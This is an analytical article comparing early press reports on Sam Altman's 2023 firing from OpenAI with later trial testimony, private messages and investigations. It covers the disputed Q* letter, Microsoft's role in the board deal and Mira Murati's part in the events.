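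Examples of Altman's alleged conduct emerged slowly. On Monday, Business Insider reported that Sutskever had given staff two examples: Altman had assigned two people the same project, and had given two directors different opinions of the same employee. A more serious example concerned Toner. Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) summarised reports, including in the *Times*, that Altman had confronted Toner over an academic paper he considered too critical of OpenAI and too kind to Anthropic. In December the *Times* added that Altman had told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley told them this was "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokeswoman said that Altman remembered the conversations differently.

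Bloomberg's November reports had lacked an allegation this specific. The December article also supported two of Bloomberg's weaker claims. Three people told the *Times* that directors feared Altman was not sharing all of the chip plans with them. The venture was therefore a real grievance, but the complaint was about secrecy, while Bloomberg had stressed the use of OpenAI's name and the new companies' governance. The *Times* also reported that Altman had promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level in October, which fits Bloomberg's unattributed claim about lost responsibilities. Two people said Sutskever then threatened to resign, a claim his lawyer called "categorically false".

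*The Washington Post* reported in December that a small number of senior leaders had complained to the board that autumn about Altman, including of abusive behaviour, but it gave few concrete details. By then reporters had had three weeks to find people on the board's side, while Bloomberg had produced its Friday account in one evening.

### The letter about Q*

Reuters published the most dramatic explanation on Wednesday 22 November, at around 3 p.m. Pacific according to Synthedia's *What is OpenAI's Q*. *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people who said staff researchers had written to the directors about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The project, Q* (pronounced "Q-Star"), could reportedly solve mathematical problems at a schoolchild's level, which made researchers optimistic about its future abilities. Reuters said it had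 not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do, and described the letter as one item on a longer list of grievances.

Heath noted at The Verge that Reuters had at first reported Murati telling staff that the letter "precipitated the board's actions". A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI was precipitated by letter*, preserves the original headline. In the version The Jerusalem Post carried, Murati had only mentioned Q* and said that a letter existed. OpenAI replied that Murati had told staff what the media were about to report, without commenting on whether it was accurate, and Reuters added this to the article.

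Heath wrote that OpenAI's spokesperson had "refuted" the report. Readers on LessWrong rightly objected that the spokesperson had denied only that Murati confirmed the report. A person familiar with the matter went further, telling The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* also stated flatly that no letter about Q* had reached the board. According to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), two people familiar with the board's thinking then told the news site The Messenger the same thing, and said it was unclear whether anyone had written such a letter.

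Reuters was probably wrong about the letter, or at least about its reaching the board. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’*, a blog post from before the later denials, pointed out that Reuters had two sources and The Verge had one, but the number of sources matters less than what each could know. People close to the directors were best placed to know what the board had received, and they had little reason to hide a warning that would have given the board the justification everyone was demanding.

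The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* noted that The Information reported on the Q* project and staff concerns about it, but not on the letter. In a later interview, Altman called the Q* report "an unfortunate leak". BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q\* AI Breakthrough?* took this as a sign that the concerns in the letter were real, but his remark supports only the existence of the project. Murati said in the same interview that the events had nothing to do with AI safety.

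Critics at the time mostly targeted this kind of coverage. Pixel Envy attacked a *Fast Company* article that relied solely on speculation on X to report a possible breakthrough, and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the article. Platformer praised The Information for "outstanding work" on the whole story. A search found no Bloomberg article repeating Reuters' claim about the letter, but a passing mention is hard to rule out because Bloomberg has a paywall and often rewrites its articles.

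## What testimony, messages and later investigations show

Readers had to take most of these reports on trust in November 2023, but they can now check many of them against private messages and sworn testimony. Most of this evidence came out through *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which was tried in spring 2026.

### The later record and its gaps

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to make money. The firing was a side issue, but it was relevant to whether the jury could believe Altman. The verdict in May 2026 depended on whether Musk had sued in time, so the jury never decided whether the directors had good reason to dismiss Altman.

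Opposing lawyers chose which documents to put forward. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of them before the trial and called them "a partial record selected to support [Musk's] claims". When the court unsealed the pre-trial depositions (sworn interviews) of Altman, Sutskever, Murati, Nadella, Toner and McCauley, The Verge (2026) noted that these were also only partial. Selection is less of a concern for two relevant exhibits, the messages between Murati and Nadella and the Slack post in which Toner announced Shear's appointment. A catalogue on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, lists both a plaintiff's number and a defence number for each, so both sides evidently thought these exhibits would help them.

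The evidence from outside the court has other weaknesses. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing but published only a short summary of the findings, in March 2024. Toner gave the first long account from a director on a podcast in May 2024, but she was defending a decision that had cost her a board seat. Two books followed in 2025, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, and *The New Yorker* published a long investigation of Altman in April 2026. All three draw on interviews with insiders, some of them unnamed, so they can have the same sourcing problem as the news reports they might be used to check.

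### Bloomberg's main claims against the later evidence

In the verdicts below, a Bloomberg report that someone planned to do something counts as true if the plan existed, even if it failed the same night, and as false if nobody had such a plan.

| Bloomberg's claim | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nadella played a central part in the effort to bring Altman back | Nadella texted Altman from Saturday morning and vetted board candidates on Tuesday | Borne out |
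| Microsoft had a few minutes' notice of the firing | Murati phoned 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman | Borne out |
| Microsoft would accept Altman's return only if the board resigned | Microsoft went along with a board that kept D'Angelo | Not borne out |
| The directors had agreed in principle to resign | Altman's side believed something close to this; the directors' side of it is missing | Unresolved |
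| Murati planned to rehire Altman | Murati told Altman that D'Angelo knew about the rehiring | Borne out |
| The directors were searching for their own chief executive | Toner testified that they discussed Dario Amodei; they appointed Shear | Borne out |
| Taylor would be on the new board | Taylor became chairman | Borne out |
| Altman might sit on a transitional board | Tuesday's messages point to such a plan, but Altman rejoined the board only in March 2024 | Partly borne out |
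| Microsoft would get at least an observer, and perhaps full seats | Microsoft got an observer seat and no vote | Partly borne out |
| A clash over safety and speed lay behind the firing | The directors stress honesty and oversight, including oversight of safety | Partly borne out |

### Safety or candour

OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review contradicts Bloomberg's Friday explanation on almost every point. According to the summary, the firing resulted from a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that finding, which it announced on the day Altman rejoined the board. But the directors who fired Altman, who had no wish to help him, have said much the same. In Bloomberg's own report from the trial, Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*,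 the former directors attributed the firing to concerns about Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Sutskever testified that he had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year.

Sutskever had also put his complaints about Altman in a 52-page memo to the board. In a passage that The Verge (2026) quoted from a deposition, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of weakening the company's executives and of turning them against each other. The memo gives some support to Bloomberg's unattributed claim that Sutskever had appealed to the other directors and won some of them over.

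Some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety, though, so Bloomberg's explanation can't simply be dismissed. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, whose account did not match Altman's, and made sure the model went through the review. Hagey's book describes a similar case from the winter of 2022. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt, also covers it. Altman told the directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

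The launch of ChatGPT is harder to classify. Toner and McCauley testified that they got no advance notice and found out from screenshots on social media. McCauley called this "extremely concerning". According to the filings GeekWire read, Altman answered that the release was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He conceded that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about that release.

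Hao's book quotes Sutskever as saying that Altman was not the person who should have "the finger on the button" for artificial general intelligence. So safety seems to have been why the directors cared so much about trust. On Friday, Bloomberg had instead described a disagreement over how fast to build and sell AI. The later evidence mostly shows that the directors felt they could not rely on what Altman told them, as the board said publicly on the day it fired him.

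Bloomberg's largest omission concerned Murati, whom its November coverage showed only as an executive trying to undo what the board had done. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, an article for The Verge, Field (2026) relayed accounts that Murati had passed Sutskever screenshots and other material that went into the memo. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Murati disputes the implication. In a March 2024 message to staff, she wrote that the board had asked her for feedback, that she had told it only what she'd already told Altman, and that "I fought the actions aggressively" (The Decoder, 2024). In testimony she called her concerns "completely management related". Toner and Murati may both be right, since someone can supply the evidence for a decision and then oppose it.

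### Microsoft and the new board

The messages in GeekWire's account show that Nadella was more deeply involved than Bloomberg knew. He texted Altman at 7:42 a.m. Pacific time on Saturday to say he had "one idea". At 8:25 that evening he sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, whose lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary and could file them on Monday. The subsidiary would let Microsoft "support Sam in whatever way is needed", which is very close to the promise Bloomberg had reported earlier that day. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that hiring OpenAI's staff would have cost roughly $25 billion. He said that doing so "was definitely not my preferred thing", but he thought it would be worse if they left for a competitor.

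By Tuesday Microsoft was vetting possible directors by text. Altman asked whether one candidate would be acceptable, and Nadella wrote "No". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave another a "strong strong no". GeekWire identified that candidate as Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud, after the name came out at the trial. Bloomberg had reported on Saturday that investors were reviewing a list of candidates, but not that Microsoft, which had no vote on the board, was rejecting candidates.

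People familiar with Microsoft's thinking had told Bloomberg on Monday that the company would accept Altman's return to OpenAI only if the board resigned, but the same thread undercuts that claim. Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had fired him. Smith objected to Summers as "too risky", Altman asked, "can you guys live with it?", and Microsoft accepted the proposal. The board's resignation may have been a real bargaining position on Monday, but it was not a requirement. Bloomberg reported that Altman had stayed off the board "in order to get the deal done". Altman was blunter about the terms, writing "it's bullshit but i want to save this".

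The plan had been different earlier on Tuesday, when Nadella asked Altman whether the board would still be Summers, one other person "and you three", and Altman was talking about five members. "You three" presumably included Altman, though the phrase is too vague to prove it. If it did, Bloomberg's report that he might join a transitional board described a proposal under discussion, which he gave up within hours. Altman also told Nadella that Summers was confirmed and the other places were "still up in air", so Bloomberg's statement on Sunday that Taylor "will be" on the board was right about the outcome but probably too confident about the state of the talks.

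The timing of the final deal is uncertain. GeekWire reports that the three-person board emerged "by evening", but that Altman sent a message thanking Microsoft at 2:38 p.m. If 2:38 p.m. is right, the deal's outline was settled hours before OpenAI announced it.

Microsoft seems not to have pushed for its own seat on OpenAI's board. When Scott joked about leaving Microsoft for six months to join the board, Nadella replied with a thumbs-down. Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024.

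### Sunday 19 November, hour by hour

Bloomberg's report that Murati planned to rehire Altman and Brockman appeared minutes before the news that Shear had replaced her. At the time, it looked like the clearest reporting error of the week. The 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged around those hours make it possible to judge the report more closely, once the timestamps are aligned.

Field's article gives the time of the central exchange as "around 2:30am on Monday morning". That can't be Pacific time, because Murati was still telling Altman that the directors wanted a new chief executive "in place tonight", and by 2:30 a.m. in California Shear's appointment had been public for hours. If the time is in Coordinated Universal Time, the exchange took place at about 6:30 p.m. on Sunday in San Francisco, which fits the other evidence. The same error may affect the article's description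 of the 78 messages as running from Sunday evening to Monday morning.

The time of Toner's Slack post is less clear. The Hugging Face catalogue lists it at 1:42 a.m. Coordinated Universal Time, or 5:42 p.m. Pacific, but also describes it as late on Sunday night. The earlier time is hard to believe because it would mean that the whole staff knew about Shear before Murati told Altman, and that Bloomberg was still reporting an unfinished search well after OpenAI's employees had learned the result.

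| Pacific time | Event | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|
| By 12:35 p.m. | Bloomberg reports that the talks have stalled | Internet Archive copy |
| About 6:30 p.m. | Murati tells Altman that things look "directionally very bad" | Converted from Field's 2:30 a.m. |
| Soon afterwards | Murati tells Altman about Shear | Order of the messages |
| By 8:26 p.m. | Bloomberg reports Murati's plan to rehire Altman | A summary's timestamp, if in China time |
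| Minutes later | The Information reports that Shear has the job | Robison's account in *Fortune* |
| Evening, hour unknown | Toner announces Shear on Slack | Conflicting labels |
| Shortly before midnight | Nadella says Altman and Brockman will join Microsoft | Public post |

Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration". Altman and Nadella answered that it would not work and that they needed to prepare a "plan b". Altman then asked Murati for news, adding "satya and others anxious", and she replied, "Directionally very bad". *Fortune* (2026) reported that the exchange became a source of countless memes. Altman asked to join the meeting, but Murati said the board didn't want him there. The directors had explained their reasons to her and were sure of their decision. She wrote that their choice to replace her was a "rando twitch guy" and that she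 was "hoping Satya can help undo this".

In the messages, Altman also asked Murati whether D'Angelo knew she had rehired him, and she said yes. This strongly supports Bloomberg's article, which said she planned to rehire Altman and was negotiating with D'Angelo. The article was, if anything, cautious, since Murati and Altman were privately treating the rehiring as done. It is unclear whether the rehiring had any legal force, given that the directors were about to remove Murati.

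The article was also right about the second search. Toner testified that the board had discussed merging with Anthropic and making Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, according to Lopatto's (2026) courtroom report for The Verge. She had thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

Bloomberg accurately reported a plan that failed, and *Fortune* (2023) fairly summed it up the next day as an effort that "fell through". The weakness in Bloomberg's report was its timing. If the converted times are right, Murati and Altman may have known for up to two hours that the directors had picked someone else when Bloomberg reported that the board might not find anyone suitable. Bloomberg's sources may have spoken earlier in the day, or they may have known and kept quiet. Murati and Microsoft had not given up. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella,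 2023) announced the hiring of Altman and also welcomed Shear.

The messages are less helpful on whether the directors had agreed in principle to resign. Altman asked Murati why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". He was writing privately to an ally, so he probably believed it, and someone could have told a reporter the same thing in good faith. But the directors could have wanted Altman back without agreeing to leave. Early on Monday Murati told Scott that they were "close to having the board resign", and Scott asked, "For real this time?" Microsoft had evidently heard it before. The report therefore quite likely came from people on Altman's side who were sincere but too hopeful, though one or more directors could still have offered to resign and then changed their minds.

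It now looks doubtful that the directors had largely refused to engage with Altman until Monday, as "several people" claimed in Bloomberg's Tuesday article. The directors did shut him out of Sunday evening's meeting, but D'Angelo had been working on a compromise with him before that.

### Who was talking to reporters

In their *New Yorker* investigation, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, Farrow and Marantz (2026) describe how Altman's side tried to sway public opinion. While the board stayed silent, lawyers set up in a home office next to Altman's bedroom and advisers built a public case for his return. Chris Lehane, a political strategist, urged an aggressive social media campaign and has insisted that the firing was a coup by "effective altruists", followers of a movement that tries to do the most good and has often worried about AI. Brian Chesky stayed in touch with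 Kara Swisher and passed criticism of the board on to her.

On Tuesday Bloomberg named Chesky as Altman's representative in the talks. Chesky was therefore both a negotiator for one side and a source for Swisher, a journalist covering the talks. This is direct evidence of an overlap that readers could previously only suspect, but it does not show that Chesky spoke to Bloomberg, or that Swisher published what he said without checking it.

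On Sunday morning Scott emailed Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, with "our best understanding of what was going on". In the email, which Internal Tech Emails (2026) published in *The fate of civilization is at stake*, Scott wrote that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss". Bloomberg had led with friction between the two men on Friday night, so the email can't have been the source of that report, and the report could have influenced Scott. The email does show that Microsoft had a version of events ready for its press office while officially declining to comment.

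The directors had almost nothing comparable. Their Sunday statement complained of Altman's "lack of transparency", again without giving an example. Murati, who could have supplied examples, told Nadella something like "I'm not putting my name on this", apparently about that statement. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and uninterested in telling her own team that conversations with her had contributed to the firing.

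The sources' stake in the outcome does not make the reporting false, since they also had firsthand knowledge of events. Several of Bloomberg's claims that suited Altman's camp have turned out to be accurate, including Microsoft's short notice, Nadella's support and Murati's plan. The sources' interests show more in the claims that created pressure. Microsoft's condition was softer than its people suggested, and the directors' promise to resign remains unproven. Interested sources are probably most reliable about what their own side has done, and least reliable about what their side will insist on or what the other side has conceded.

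People's interests also affect what they leave out, even when they speak under their own names. In an interview at Bloomberg's technology conference in June 2026, Murati discussed the firing with Emily Chang, who had shared the byline on the report about Murati's plan (CEOInterviews, *Mira Murati on AI governance*). Murati said that she had acted quickly because the board's decision could have been catastrophic, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise. 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report, sets those remarks beside Toner's line about the wind. In November 2023, Bloomberg had no director's account of Murati to print next to hers.
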